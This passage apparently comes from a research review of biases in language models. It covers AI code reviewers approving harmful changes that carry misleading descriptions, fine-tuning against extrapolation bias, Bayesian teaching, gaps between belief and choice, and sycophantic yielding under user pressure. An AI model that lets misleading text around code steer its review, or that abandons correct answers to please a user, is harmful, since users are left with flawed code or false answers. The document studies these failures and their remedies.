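| DeepSeek V3 | 96.8 | 53.8 | 32.8 | 29.1 | 95.2 |

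The drop in warnings exaggerates the harm because, with a neutral prompt, the models flagged repaired files about as often as flawed ones, and most of their warnings about flawed files did not identify the real flaw. Under the "bug-free" prompt, DeepSeek V3 flagged 43 percentage points fewer flawed files but found the real flaw only about 4 points less often. GPT-4o-mini, by contrast, lost nearly all of its correct findings.

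In *Words Speak Louder Than Code*, Shahriar, Cai and colleagues (2026) tested eight models, keeping the code fixed and changing only the information around it. Correct warnings and false alarms rose and fell together by nearly the same amount. On Park and colleagues' curve, the context seems to have moved the neutral point, δ, without making the models better at telling flawed code from sound code.

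Mitropoulos and colleagues then tested two remedies on harmful changes with misleading descriptions. GitHub Copilot, a programming assistant, approved or gave unclear advice on 12 of 34 such changes. When told to ignore the descriptions and examine only the code, it caught all 12. Deleting the main description let Claude Code catch 11 of the 16 cases it had missed, and adding the instruction brought its total to 16 of 17.

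A revised version of the study tested more thorough deletion. Claude Code had accepted all 17 harmful changes and CodeRabbit, another review tool, 15 of 16. Deleting the main description lowered these numbers to 5 and 11. Also deleting the programmer's shorter notes and the comments inside the code lowered them to 1 and 3, the same as when the changes carried no misleading text.

Deleting information looks more dependable than telling a model to ignore it, because some of Claude Code's reviews still referred to information it had been told to ignore. *Trusting the Tool* (2026) cites another study in which separating code from unverifiable comments worked better than telling models to distrust the comments. It also cites a test of 100 samples in which misleading comments had no significant effect on frontier models, so the benefit of removing them may depend on the model.

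Mitropoulos and colleagues tested these remedies only on harmful changes, so they could not measure false alarms. A reviewer that rejected every change would have scored perfectly. This is a concern because models flag most repaired files even with a neutral prompt. A fair test would include sound changes with accurate descriptions and count how many the reviewer wrongly rejects.

Deleting a description is likely to do the most harm when the description is accurate. If a programmer removes a safety check because another part of the program already performs it, the description may be the only place where the programmer explains this, and a reviewer without it could reject a good change. One of the 17 harmful changes escaped detection under every condition, which Mitropoulos and colleagues attribute to a flaw that affects only unusual configurations. Deleting text could not have helped in that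 case because the reviewer needed more information about how people use the program.

A reviewer could instead judge the code alone first, then read the description and check each factual claim against the code. If the two reviews disagree, a person could look at the claim that changed the result, much as Cuccarese compares rankings made with and without company names. None of these experiments tested this procedure, and it would work only for claims the reviewer can check.

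## Fine-tuning and instructions for forecasts and belief revision

A model can draw the wrong conclusion from an accurate prompt, for example by forecasting another good month for a share after a single good one. Deleting misleading sentences from the prompt can't correct such errors. Researchers have instead tried instructions and fine-tuning, which means training an existing model further on chosen examples. Fine-tuning has worked better, but it requires correct answers or a formal model of the task. Even then, a model that gives accurate probabilities may make choices that don't follow from them.

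### Errors of preference and errors of belief

In *Behavioral Economics of AI*, Bini, Cong and colleagues (2026) tested twelve models from 2022 to 2024 on sixteen questions that psychologists had used to study human biases. Ten questions test beliefs, such as how much one can learn from a small sample. The other six test preferences, which here means attitudes to risk and delay rather than favoring particular companies or sources.

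One preference question has two parts. In the first, you have received $1,000 and choose between another $500 for certain and an even chance of another $1,000. In the second, you have received $2,000 and choose between losing $500 for certain and an even chance of losing $1,000. In both parts, the options are to end up with $1,500 for certain or to have an even chance of ending up with $1,000 or $2,000. Most people take the certain amount in the first part and gamble in the second, so describing the outcomes as gains or losses changes their choice.

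Bini and colleagues judged beliefs against Bayes' rule and preferences against expected utility theory, under which a person values each final outcome, weights that value by the outcome's probability and picks the option with the highest total. In the two-part question, they counted an answer as rational only if the model took the certain amount both times. Gambling both times is just as consistent, so the score partly measures caution.

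The four largest recent models in the test gave mostly rational answers to between five and ten of the ten belief questions. They mostly made the same mistake as people on three to five of the six preference questions. Newer models were 41 percentage points more likely than older ones to answer belief questions rationally, but 23 points less likely to answer preference questions rationally. The researchers suggest that training on human ratings may have made the newer models' preferences more like people's.

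One belief question tests confirmation bias with another of Wason's puzzles, in which the solver chooses the cards that could prove a rule false. GPT-4, Claude 3 Opus and Gemini 1.5 Pro were right in all 100 attempts, while Llama 3 70B was right in 24. The puzzle is famous, so the models may have learned the answer from their training text. That would help explain why models can solve this puzzle but still choose one-sided tests in the number puzzle.

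The researchers then added instructions to the prompt:

| Instruction | Compared with | Questions | Change in rational answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Think as a rational investor who uses expected utility | No instruction | Preferences | +4.3 points |
| Think as a rational investor who uses expected utility | No instruction | Beliefs | +3.3 points |
| Think as a real-world retail investor | No instruction | Preferences | −3.9 points |
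| Rational investor, plus a four-step procedure for calculating expected utility | Rational investor alone | Three on risk | About −10 points, not significant |
| Rational investor, plus a summary of human biases to avoid | Rational investor alone | Three on risk | About −29 points |

The one-sentence instruction helped a little with both belief and preference questions. Both gains are uncertain, because the gain on beliefs was only marginally significant and the gain on preferences comes from only six questions. The best models also had little room to improve on the belief questions.

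The summary of human biases hurt much more than the short instruction helped, even though it ended by telling the model to avoid the mistakes it described. Bini and colleagues blame information overload. Human-like answers rose by about 20 points, so another possibility is that describing these answers made the models more likely to give them. Testing an equally long text on another subject would help separate these explanations.

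### Training a model not to extend recent trends

Suppose a share returns 1%, −2%, 0% and then 8% in four successive months. A forecaster with *extrapolation bias* gives the 8% too much weight and expects another good month. But one month's return is a very weak predictor of the next, and large US companies have tended to do slightly worse after a good month.

Gao, Jiang and Yan (2026), in *Debiasing LLMs by Fine-tuning*, measured this bias in Qwen3-32B. They gave the model twelve months of returns for S&P 500 companies, without names or dates, and asked for the next month's return. Each extra percentage point in the latest month raised the forecast by 0.394 points, so the 8% month above would add about 3.2 points. In the real data, the next month's return was 0.048 points lower for each extra point, or about 0.4 points lower after the 8% month.

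To correct the bias, they fine-tuned the model on examples that paired a series of numbers with a better forecast. Some of the series were artificial and followed a known rule:

next value = ρ × latest value + random noise

The best forecasts for the next two steps are then ρ and ρ² times the latest value. If ρ is 0.2 and the latest value is 40, these forecasts are 8 and 1.6. Gao and colleagues calculated the targets for about 30,000 such examples.

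Nobody knows the best forecast for a real share, so in a separate exercise the researchers used the return that actually followed as the training target. Any single return is mostly noise, but a model can learn the average relationship from many of them. The researchers trained the model on data from 2001 to 2011, used 2012 to 2015 to decide when to stop training, and tested it on 2016 to 2024.

They trained it with *low-rank adaptation*, or LoRA, which leaves the original parameters alone and learns a small correction to them. For each large table of parameters W₀ that LoRA adjusts, the new table is:

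W = W₀ + BA

If W₀ is a 4,000 × 4,000 matrix, it holds 16 million numbers. With a 4,000 × 8 matrix for B and an 8 × 4,000 matrix for A, LoRA trains only 64,000. B starts at zero, so the model is unchanged when training begins. The effect of BA depends on the activations it multiplies, whereas Park and colleagues' dial adds the same amount whatever the prompt contains. LoRA can therefore change how strongly a model responds to a piece of evidence.

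The table shows how much one extra percentage point in the latest month changed the forecast in the test period:

| Version | Change in forecast |
|---|---|
| No remedy | +0.394 |
| Told it is a "sophisticated rational investor" | +0.430 |
| Warned about extrapolation bias | +0.234 |
| Fine-tuned | −0.120 |
| Actual change in the next month's return | −0.048 |

Telling the model to be rational slightly increased the bias, while the warning removed less than half of it. Fine-tuning came much closer to the real relationship, but the fine-tuned model predicted reversals 2.5 times as strong as those that occurred. Reversals may have been stronger in the years it trained on.

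The artificial series gave a similar result. Gao and colleagues checked whether the model's forecasts tended to be too high after it revised them upward. Their measure is zero if there is no such tendency and negative if the model overreacts. Before training, it ranged from −0.456 for series of pure noise to −0.260 for the most persistent series. After training, it ranged from −0.073 to −0.003, and none of the six values differed significantly from zero.

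However, the paper's descriptive statistics show that fine-tuning made the model's stock forecasts too high on average. The original model's average forecast was a return of 1.1% a month, the same as the average real return. The fine-tuned model's average was 2.9%, which compounds to about 41% a year instead of 14%. A quarter of the original forecasts were losses of 2% or more, while at least three-quarters of the fine-tuned ones were gains of 1% or more. The main analysis couldn't detect this error because it removes each company's and each month's average before testing for extrapolation.

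Fine-tuning thus improved the model's response to evidence but made its forecasts too optimistic on average. Subtracting 1.8 points from every forecast would correct this, but a user would first have to notice the bias. The forecasts also remained poor predictors of individual shares' returns, explaining about 0.1% of the variation once company and month averages were removed. Their relationship with returns was now weakly positive, whereas before fine-tuning it had been negative.

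Gao and colleagues say that LoRA preserves a model's general abilities, but they report no test of this. They also hid the companies' names, so the experiment doesn't show whether the model would still favour particular companies.

### Learning from an ideal Bayesian's guesses

Correct answers may not be the best training data. In *Bayesian Teaching Enables Probabilistic Reasoning in Large Language Models*, Qiu, Sha and colleagues (2025) trained models to recommend flights using two kinds of example. One kind always showed the right recommendation, while the other showed the best guess possible from the evidence so far, even if it was wrong.

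Each conversation had five rounds. In each round the model recommended one of three flights and then learned which one the user wanted. The 624 simulated users differed in their preferences for departure time, duration, number of stops and price, which the model had to infer from their choices.

The guesses came from a program called the Bayesian Assistant, which keeps a probability for every possible set of preferences and updates it by Bayes' rule. In a simplified round with only four possible kinds of user, all equally likely, the options are Flight 1 (10 hours 15 minutes, $100), Flight 2 (4 hours 24 minutes, $750) and Flight 3 (7 hours 13 minutes, $370). The user picks Flight 2.

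| Kind of user | Probability before | Would pick | Probability after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cares only about price | 25% | Flight 1 | 0% |
| Cares only about duration | 25% | Flight 2 | 50% |
| Cares mostly about duration, a little about price | 25% | Flight 2 | 50% |
| Cares equally about both | 25% | Flight 3 | 0% |

The choice has a likelihood of 1 for the two kinds of user who would make it and 0 for the others. Each of those two kinds then has a probability of 0.25 / (0.25 + 0.25) = 0.5.

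Suppose that in the next round one flight takes 5 hours 20 minutes and costs $290, and another takes 5 hours 5 minutes and costs $370. A user who cares only about duration would take the second, but one who also cares about price might take the first. The conversation doesn't show whether this user cares about price, so an example with the correct answer would train the model to give an answer it had no way of knowing. The Bayesian Assistant's guess always follows from the conversation, so the model can learn a consistent rule from its guesses.

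This is a likely reason for the following results, which are percentages of correct recommendations after the last round. Random guessing would score 33%, and the Bayesian Assistant scored 81% on flights. The models were trained only on flights.

| Task | Model | Before training | Trained on correct answers | Trained on Bayesian guesses |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Flights | Gemma 2 9B | 37 | 61 | 76 |
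| Flights | Llama 3 8B | 38 | 62 | 75 |
| Flights | Qwen 2.5 7B | 37 | 53 | 68 |
| Hotels | Gemma 2 9B | 37 | 53 | 66 |
| Hotels | Llama 3 8B | 41 | 56 | 65 |
| Hotels | Qwen 2.5 7B | 36 | 48 | 59 |
| Web shopping | Gemma 2 9B | 54 | 61 | 73 |
| Web shopping | Llama 3 8B | 59 | 63 | 70 |
| Web shopping | Qwen 2.5 7B | 43 | 66 | 69 |

Like the training that taught models to look for counterexamples, *Bayesian teaching* is a form of distillation. It did better than training on correct answers in every row, but its advantage was smaller on shopping (3 to 12 points) than on flights (13 to 15 points). The noise in correct answers should average out over enough examples, so the advantage might also shrink with more training data.

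The shopping result is the most useful for ordinary decisions. The products had real descriptions, and the possible preferences were too varied for anyone to write a Bayesian Assistant for them. Training on a simple task with a known solution still improved performance on this harder task, though models trained directly on shopping did even better.

The training's benefit was less clear with real people. Qiu and colleagues recruited 500 people to choose flights. The untrained models did well from the start but did not improve as they saw more choices. Google Research's *Teaching LLMs to reason like Bayesians* explains that untrained models often fall back on simple assumptions, such as that everyone wants the cheapest option. That is often a good guess for real people. Models trained on Bayesian guesses did improve with each round, but overtook the untrained models in only some model families.

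The Bayesian Assistant began by treating all 624 sets of preferences as equally likely, which suited the simulated users but did not reflect what most real travellers want. The untrained models' initial assumptions about preferences were partly right about real travellers. Someone training a model for real customers would want a teacher that starts from the preferences most customers have and still adapts to customers who differ.

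### Why better beliefs may not lead to better choices

Qiu and colleagues also prompted the models to report what they had inferred about the user, for instance by rating the user's preference about price from 1 to 5. Recommendations calculated from these ratings were generally more accurate than the models' direct recommendations, so the models weren't making full use of what they had inferred.

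Zheng (2026), in *When AI Knows but Still Chooses Wrong*, found a larger gap of this kind in eight OpenAI models. In each trial, a model chose between a bond that always paid $3 and a stock that either paid $10 or lost $10. A good stock paid $10 three-quarters of the time and a bad stock only a quarter of the time, and the model didn't know which kind it had. If the stock is good with probability p, its average payoff in dollars is:

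10p − 5

The stock's average payoff exceeds the bond's $3 only when p is above 80%. Starting from 50%, one gain raises p to 75% and the average payoff to $2.50. A second gain raises p to 90% and the average payoff to $4.

Before each choice, the model received an image, such as a smiling basketball player, and described what the image brought to mind. Although the instructions said the image had nothing to do with the investment, the models chose the stock 16.8 percentage points more often after positive images than after negative ones. Their stated probabilities hardly changed and stayed close to what Bayes' rule would give.

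Telling the models to decide from their own probability estimates did not remove the gap. They would have earned significantly more by following those estimates. The GPT-5 models were less affected than the older ones.

The title's claim that the models "know" the right answer may be too strong. The models normally stated a probability only after choosing and seeing the payoff, which gave them new evidence. When Zheng asked for the probability straight after the image, positive and negative images changed both the probability and the choice. The models may therefore have had a biased estimate when they chose and formed a sound one only later.

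Sun, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Diagnosing and Improving Probabilistic Reasoning in Large Language Models*, offer a way to measure how much each fault costs. They split the total loss from a decision in two:

total loss = loss from the stated belief + loss between belief and choice

The first part is what a model would lose by acting on its stated probability instead of the true one. The second is the further loss from choosing something else. Take the stock above when p is really 90%, so that the stock is worth $4 and the bond $3:

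| Stated probability | Choice | Loss from belief | Loss between belief and choice | Total loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 70% | Bond | $1 | $0 | $1 |
| 85% | Bond | $0 | $1 | $1 |
| 70% | Stock | $1 | −$1 | $0 |

In the first row, a more accurate belief would correct the choice. In the second, the belief is already accurate enough that correcting it further would not change the choice. In the last row, the model makes the right choice despite its stated belief.

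The mix of errors depended on the model and how much it reasoned. With reasoning, GPT-5.5, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and two Gemini 3 models made no errors on the simplest problems, and they did worse on harder ones mainly because their beliefs were inaccurate. Without reasoning, GPT-5.5 lost a good deal of performance even on simple problems because its choices did not always follow from its beliefs. When Sun and colleagues gave it the probability, GPT-5.5 chose the option that probability implied only 87% to 90% of the time without reasoning, but did so reliably with reasoning.

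They then trained models by rewarding accurate probabilities, good decisions or both. Rewarding accurate probabilities improved the stated probabilities but not necessarily the decisions, while rewarding good decisions improved only the decisions. Rewarding both improved both, but the gains depended on asking the questions in the same format during training and testing.

This makes sense given how a language model works. Estimating how likely an outcome is and choosing what to do are separate tasks, and the model doesn't have to use its estimate when it makes the choice. Training on one task rewards only good answers to that task. A choice also depends on the payoffs and on how much risk is acceptable, and a more accurate probability doesn't correct errors in how the model weighs those.

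The choice of training examples can affect this link too. In *Bayesian Fine-tuning Yields Language Models that are as Bayesian as their Beliefs Allow*, Tsvilodub, Waldis and colleagues (2026) used the activations of the flight-trained Gemma models to estimate what each had inferred about the user. The model trained on Bayesian guesses made the same recommendation as the Bayesian Assistant 84% of the time, and calculating recommendations from its inferred beliefs raised agreement only to 86%. For the model trained on correct answers, the same calculation raised agreement from 69% to 78%, so that model left more of its information unused.

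The researchers also replaced part of each model's internal record of the user's preferences and checked whether its recommendations changed exactly when they should. The model trained on Bayesian guesses scored 77% and the other 52%, where 50% is chance. Bayesian teaching seems to strengthen the connection between a model's beliefs and its choices, although the evidence comes from a single task.

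A simpler remedy is to ask the model only for its belief and let an ordinary program make the choice. This keeps the choice consistent with the belief, but the payoffs must be expressed as numbers. This method also can't correct a biased belief, and Zheng showed that an irrelevant image can bias a belief if the question immediately follows the image.

Fine-tuning can also change a model's choices unintentionally. Zheng trained copies of GPT-4o-mini on invented financial news. The copy trained on good news then chose the stock 59% of the time, compared with 34% for the copy trained on bad news. Training on positive and negative restaurant reviews produced a smaller gap, 51% compared with 42%. A company that fine-tunes a model on cheerful marketing text could unintentionally make it more willing to take financial risks.

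### What each method needs

| Method | What someone has to supply |
|---|---|
| Instruction to be rational | A sentence in the prompt |
| Fine-tuning on calculated forecasts | The rule that generates the data |
| Fine-tuning on what happened | Many similar past cases with known outcomes |
| Bayesian teaching | A full formal model of at least one training task |
| Rewarding beliefs and decisions | True probabilities and the cost of each mistake |

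Instructions achieved the least of these methods, but they also have the fewest requirements. The other methods need either known answers or a formal model, and many ordinary decisions have neither. An employer never learns how well the rejected applicants would have done. A company considering a merger has few comparable cases, and the result may take years to appear. When a model chooses which of two news articles to show someone, people may disagree about which choice is right.

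A formal model is just as hard to find. To apply Bayes' rule to a report of slowing sales, an analyst needs a likelihood ratio for that report, and nobody has a reliable figure for it. The analyst would also have to list every explanation worth considering, which was easy when the possibilities were 624 kinds of traveller.

Zhang, Jagadish and colleagues (2026), in *Using Probabilistic Programs to Train Inductive Reasoning in Large Language Models*, had a language model write the formal models. It generated everyday situations, such as a series of matches between athletes of unknown strength, and wrote a small program for each, specifying what was uncertain and how the evidence arose. Running the program gave a probability for every possible answer. The researchers then fine-tuned small Llama and Qwen models on thousands of these situations.

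The trained models came closer to the programs' answers on kinds of evidence they had not seen in training, and training on sports also helped with healthcare. Training on the full set of probabilities worked better than training on the average answer alone. This fits the flight results, where models also learned more from examples that reflected uncertainty than from single correct answers.

But another language model writes each program, and the program's accuracy depends on the assumptions that model puts into it. If a program includes the assumption that famous companies usually recover from bad news, it will calculate the consequences correctly and the training will pass the assumption on. A person could read the program and change the assumption, which is much easier than finding it among a model's parameters, but checking thousands of programs would take a lot of work.

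## Whether making a model firmer or more open changes both habits at once

Fine-tuning can also target how readily a model changes its answer. Developers might train a model to hold firm if it gives in to every objection, or to be more open if it ignores counter-evidence. Either change could cause the opposite problem if giving in to pressure and accepting evidence depend on the same parts of the model. In small models the two habits often rise and fall together, although training on both at once can make a model better at both resisting pressure and accepting evidence. The link is also weaker when a model can reason before answering.

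### Two rates instead of one

In *Sycophancy Suppression Can Impair Rational Updating*, Ma and colleagues asked a model a question and then sent one of two follow-up messages. If the first answer was right, the user suggested a wrong one and asked "Are you sure?", without giving any evidence. If the first answer was wrong, the model received a reference note that supported the right one. This gives two rates:

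unsupported yielding = right answers abandoned under pressure / all right first answers

rational updating = wrong answers corrected after evidence / all wrong first answers

A good model has a low first rate and a high second one. The researchers tested four small models on TruthfulQA, PopQA, algebra problems (AQuA) and claims to label true or false (EX-FEVER). These are the averages before any training:

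| Model | Unsupported yielding | Rational updating | Rational updating, note given as the user's opinion |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 70.5% | 60.7% | 53.9% |
| Llama-3.2-3B | 73.6% | 64.1% | 55.6% |
| Gemma-3-4B | 49.9% | 59.8% | 44.7% |
| Qwen3-8B | 17.1% | 53.7% | 40.0% |

All four models updated less when the same note was presented as the user's opinion. That is odd if models change their answers mainly to please users, but reasonable if they treat a reference note as better evidence than an opinion.

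A model that switched its answer after reading any note would score well on the updating rate, because every note supported the right answer and only models that had answered wrongly received one. Some notes also clarify the question as well as supplying evidence. In one example, the question asks who composed "Violin Concerto No. 1", the model answers Tchaikovsky, and the note describes Max Bruch's concerto. Several composers wrote a first violin concerto, so the note partly tells the model which one the question means. Ma and colleagues left false and conflicting evidence for later work.

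### Training for one habit at a time

The researchers then trained each model with direct preference optimisation (DPO), which uses pairs of replies to the same prompt and makes the preferred reply more probable relative to the rejected one. One set of pairs rewarded keeping a right answer under pressure, another rewarded correcting a wrong answer after evidence, and a third combined the two. The table shows how Llama-3.1-8B's rates changed, in percentage points, on questions held back from training. "Yield" is unsupported yielding, which should fall, and "update" is rational updating after a plain reference note, which should rise.

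| Dataset | Trained to resist: yield | Update | Trained to update: yield | Update | Trained on both: yield | Update |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| TruthfulQA | −26.6 | +0.1 | +20.7 | +7.8 | −20.8 | +11.9 |
| PopQA | −41.9 | +9.6 | −26.4 | +11.5 | −46.9 | +13.5 |
| EX-FEVER | −32.9 | −53.7 | +4.2 | −12.5 | −26.4 | +0.9 |
| AQuA | −25.9 | −18.3 | +11.7 | +15.0 | +11.1 | +7.3 |

On EX-FEVER, training the model to resist pressure reduced good changes of answer more than bad ones. Yielding fell by 32.9 points, while updating fell by 53.7 points with a plain note and 48.9 with a note given as the user's opinion. EX-FEVER has only two possible answers, so a model that had simply learned to repeat itself would produce this pattern. On AQuA, training the model to update raised updating by 15.0 points with a plain note, but it also raised yielding by 11.7 points. When the user presented the same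 material as an opinion, updating fell by 3.0 points.

On PopQA, every kind of training improved both habits for this model, so there was no trade-off. How much openness a model loses when it is made firmer therefore depends on the task as well as the model.

Training the four models to resist made them yield less in 12 of 16 combinations of model and dataset, and in nine of those 12 at least one of the two updating scores fell. That count overstates how regular the trade-off is, because it includes falls of any size. If training had no effect on updating, chance would still push at least one of the two scores down half the time or more. The size of the falls is better evidence, since an updating score fell by more than 10 points in five of the 12 combinations, which is hard to dismiss as noise.

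Qwen3-8B reacted differently. It rarely yielded to begin with, and training it to resist made it yield more on all four datasets, by 4.5 to 17.4 points. Ma and colleagues count these cases as failures of the training rather than as trade-offs. As with the stock prompts, a correction can harm a model that didn't need it.

### Training for both

Training on both sets of pairs improved every score in nine of the 16 combinations. Trade-offs remained on one dataset each for Llama-3.1 and Gemma, two for Llama-3.2 and three for Qwen3. Their size varied widely. Gemma's was a half-point drop in one updating score on EX-FEVER, while Llama-3.2 lost 24.3 points of updating on the same dataset.

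An earlier attempt at joint training went better. In *Teaching Models to Balance Resisting and Accepting Persuasion*, Stengel-Eskin, Hase and Bansal (2024) had two small models debate trivia questions. At each turn a model wrote several replies, some trying to persuade and others inclined to resist or accept. The researchers scored each reply by counting the right answers in it and in all the replies that followed from it. They trained models to prefer the higher-scoring of two alternatives, using equal numbers of cases in which the model should resist and cases in which it should accept.

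They tested the result on dialogues in which the other speaker pushed the model from a right answer toward a wrong one, or from a wrong answer toward a right one. The table gives the percentage of cases in which the model ended with the right answer.

| Model | Training | Kept a right answer | Corrected a wrong answer | Overall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral-7B | None | 25.3 | 65.6 | 45.4 |
| Mistral-7B | Resist only | 64.7 | 22.4 | 43.6 |
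| Mistral-7B | Balanced | 53.0 | 59.2 | 56.1 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | None | 27.1 | 59.2 | 43.2 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | Resist only | 54.7 | 19.4 | 37.1 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | Balanced | 61.7 | 60.2 | 61.0 |
| Llama-3.1-70B | None | 54.5 | 61.5 | 58.0 |
| Llama-3.1-70B | Resist only | 50.7 | 13.7 | 32.2 |
| Llama-3.1-70B | Balanced | 80.4 | 68.7 | 74.6 |

When trained only to resist persuasion, all three models became much worse at accepting corrections. Balanced training made them much firmer and left that ability roughly unchanged, though it fell slightly for Mistral and rose for the largest model. In a separate test, each answer was followed by the question "Are you sure?" The untrained 70B model's accuracy fell from 73.1% to 40.1%, while the balanced version's barely changed, from 73.2% to 73.4%.

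These results agree with Ma and colleagues' more than they first appear to. Stengel-Eskin and colleagues trained and tested on trivia. In Ma and colleagues' later experiment, joint training worked for three of the four models on PopQA, which also asks for facts about people and places. The remaining losses were mostly on algebra and true-or-false claims. The mix of examples may also matter, because Stengel-Eskin and colleagues balanced the two kinds, whereas the joint training set for Llama-3.2 had about four updating pairs for every resisting pair.

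The researchers also looked at how a trained model decides when to switch answers. The probabilities Llama-3.1-8B gave to its own answer and to the other speaker's predicted its choice with about 96% accuracy. How confident either speaker sounded made no significant difference, and neither did whether the proposed answer was right, once those probabilities were known. The training seems to have taught the model to compare the two answers and choose the one it finds more plausible. That is a good rule for trivia, where plausible answers are usually right.

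### Shared neurons and similar directions

Ma and colleagues looked inside their models for a cause of the trade-off. They scored each neuron and attention head (a part of the model that moves information between tokens) by how much its response to a follow-up message shifted the odds between the right answer and a wrong one. They did this separately for pressure and evidence. On TruthfulQA, 32 to 45 of the 50 highest-scoring neurons were the same for both kinds of message, depending on the model. Across all the datasets, the overlap was 38% to 90%, compared with less than 0.03% for two random selections.

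To check that these components matter, the researchers copied the components' activations from a run with the follow-up message into a run without it. Copying the top 5,000 components reproduced 63% to 85% of the message's effect on PopQA answers. The researchers also computed a steering direction for each habit by averaging the changes the message caused in the model's activations. The average cosine similarity between the two directions, which is 1 for identical directions and 0 for unrelated ones, ranged from 0.40 to 0.84.

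Some of this similarity would exist even if the habits were separate, because both measurements compare a conversation that has a second message with one that doesn't. Both therefore include any effect of receiving a second message, whatever it says. A neutral follow-up, such as a request to repeat the answer, would provide a baseline.

*Room to Reconsider* (Lee, 2026; not the Lee who led the stock experiment) gives another reason for caution. Lee computed a cosine of 0.785 between the directions for abandoning right answers and correcting wrong ones. Repeating the calculation with shuffled labels gave cosines of 0.6 to 0.9, so Lee withdrew the measurement. Ma and colleagues built their directions differently, but a high cosine between two averages of activations is still weaker evidence than it looks.

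If the directions do overlap, one remedy is to remove the shared part before steering. Ma and colleagues subtracted from the yielding direction, v_y, whatever lay along the updating direction, v_u:

v_y′ = v_y − (v_y · v_u / v_u · v_u) v_u

Removing the part shared with v_u, the updating direction, leaves a new direction at right angles to v_u, so a push along the new direction should not move the model along v_u. The researchers treated v_u the same way, then tested 36 settings on TruthfulQA, combining four models, three places to steer and three aims. They counted a setting as selective if both updating scores rose and yielding did not. Removing the shared part raised the number of selective settings from 5 to 10.

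That gain is fragile. The test set had only 120 questions and, judging by the percentages, many of the successes depend on one or two of them. In its best setting, Llama-3.2 abandoned two fewer right answers and corrected one more wrong answer with each kind of note. Qwen3's best setting produced one more correction. In Llama-3.1 the number of selective settings fell from two to one, and Gemma's best result came without removing the shared part. Ma and colleagues call the experiment preliminary, which seems right.

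### Current models, prompts and pruning

Shapira and colleagues found a similar link in four commercial models from 2026. They added a claim to multiple-choice questions and varied who made it. Models followed a false claim more often when it came from a textbook or an expert than when it came from the user, and more often as the source's stated accuracy rose. Telling a model that the user would never see its answer made little difference. These results suggest that models defer to users largely because they give too much weight to claims in the prompt, and that the user's approval is a smaller cause.

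They then compared how often models adopted a suggestion when it came from a user and when it came from a credible source. In half of the questions, the suggestion was right and the model's first answer was wrong, and in the other half the reverse was true.

| Model | Adopted the user's suggestion | Adopted a credible source's suggestion |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5 | 21% | 27% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 78% | 98% |

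Opus 5 would look far better than Sonnet 5 on a test of sycophancy alone, but it also ignored credible sources most of the time, including when they were right. The odds of adopting a suggestion, calculated from the percentages, were about 1.4 times as high for a credible source as for a user in Opus 5, and about 14 times as high in Sonnet 5. Sonnet 5 was too easily led, but it distinguished much more clearly between an opinion and a credible source. Opus 5 may simply have been surer of its answers.

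Changing the instructions to a single model avoids that problem. The researchers tried two system prompts, which are standing instructions placed before the conversation. One asked the model to consider whether the user's claims were correct before agreeing. The other told it to treat them as hypotheses and not to change an answer merely because the user pushed back. Neither mentioned other sources, but the prompts that most reduced deference to users also tended to reduce deference to credible sources most. The correlation was 0.87 in the commercial models and 0.90 in two open-weight models, where the comparison also included activation steering. The two kinds of deference tended to fall together, though not necessarily by equal amounts.

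The first prompt also made the model less accurate on questions that contained no user opinion to resist. It cut Llama-3.1-8B's rate of giving in to users from 57.4% to 21.8%, but lowered its score on these MMLU questions from 57.0% to 35.9%.

The strongest evidence for a shared cause comes from deleting part of the model. For each of billions of parameters, or weights, Shapira and colleagues estimated how much less likely a sycophantic answer would become if that weight, w, were zero:

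predicted effect = −w × (change in loss per unit change in w)

The loss here measures how improbable the sycophantic answer is, so a large positive effect marks a weight that supports that answer. They protected the weights that mattered most for ordinary answers, then set the top 1,000 of the rest to zero, or about one weight in ten million. They chose these weights using only cases in which a model gave in to a user. The table shows how much a claim raised the log odds of the answer it supported, before and after pruning.

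| Claim | Llama-3.1-8B, before | After | Qwen2.5-7B, before | After |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A user asserts a wrong answer | 5.59 | 3.63 | 16.37 | 9.42 |
| A reliable source asserts the right answer | 6.14 | 2.86 | 24.86 | 18.72 |

Pruning also weakened useful corrections in both models. In Llama, it weakened them by 53% and the harmful influence it was meant to remove by only 35%. In Qwen, the reductions were 25% and 42%. Scores on most other tests stayed close to their original values, so general damage is an unlikely explanation. Zeroing 1,000 random weights of similar size in the same parts of the model had little effect on sycophancy.

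The researchers also repeated the selection using only claims from reliable sources, with no user opinions. About 30% of the selected weights in Qwen and 39% in Llama matched the original 1,000. For comparison, repeating the original selection with fresh examples gave overlaps of 70% and 85%, and selecting weights for plain factual recall gave about 1%. The two habits share some weights, but much of each selection is specific to one habit, which leaves more room to separate them than the pruned models' behaviour suggests.

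### Room to reason

Shapira and colleagues told models to return only the letter of an option, and Ma and colleagues scored the candidate answers directly in their steering test. Lee's experiment suggests that such short answers exaggerate the link. Lee challenged four small models with "I don't think that's right. Are you sure?" and varied how many tokens they could write before giving a final answer.

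| Model and test | Token limit | Right answers abandoned | Wrong answers corrected | Change in accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B, MMLU | 96 | 8.4% | 12.3% | −1.3 points |
| Qwen3-4B, MMLU | 1,024 | 13.6% | 43.2% | +5.7 points |
| Qwen3-8B, MMLU | 96 | 13.0% | 21.8% | −2.6 points |
| Qwen3-8B, MMLU | 1,024 | 12.6% | 43.1% | +3.8 points |
| Qwen3-4B, science questions | 96 | 3.6% | 21.3% | −0.1 points |
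| Qwen3-4B, science questions | 1,024 | 3.6% | 49.6% | +3.9 points |

With longer replies, these models corrected two to four times as many errors, while the share of right answers they abandoned changed much less. The models received no new evidence, so these results measure self-correction rather than rational updating. They still show that a model can correct more of its mistakes without a matching increase in the right answers it abandons.

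Lee also gives a rule for when a challenge helps. If a model corrects a share c of its wrong answers and abandons a share k of its right ones, a challenge raises accuracy only when the model's starting accuracy is below:

c / (c + k)

For Qwen3-4B with long replies on MMLU, the starting accuracy below which a challenge helps is 0.432 / (0.432 + 0.136), or 76%. The model started at 66%, so the challenge raised its accuracy. A model that started at 90% with the same two rates would lose accuracy.

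Evidence from model activations supports the same conclusion. Lee trained a simple classifier on activations to predict which wrong answers a model would correct, then used it to predict which right answers the model would abandon. The classifier did better than chance when replies were short, which suggests a general tendency to switch. When replies were long, it added nothing to what the model's confidence already predicted. The activations came from before the reply, so the difference must arise while the model is writing it.

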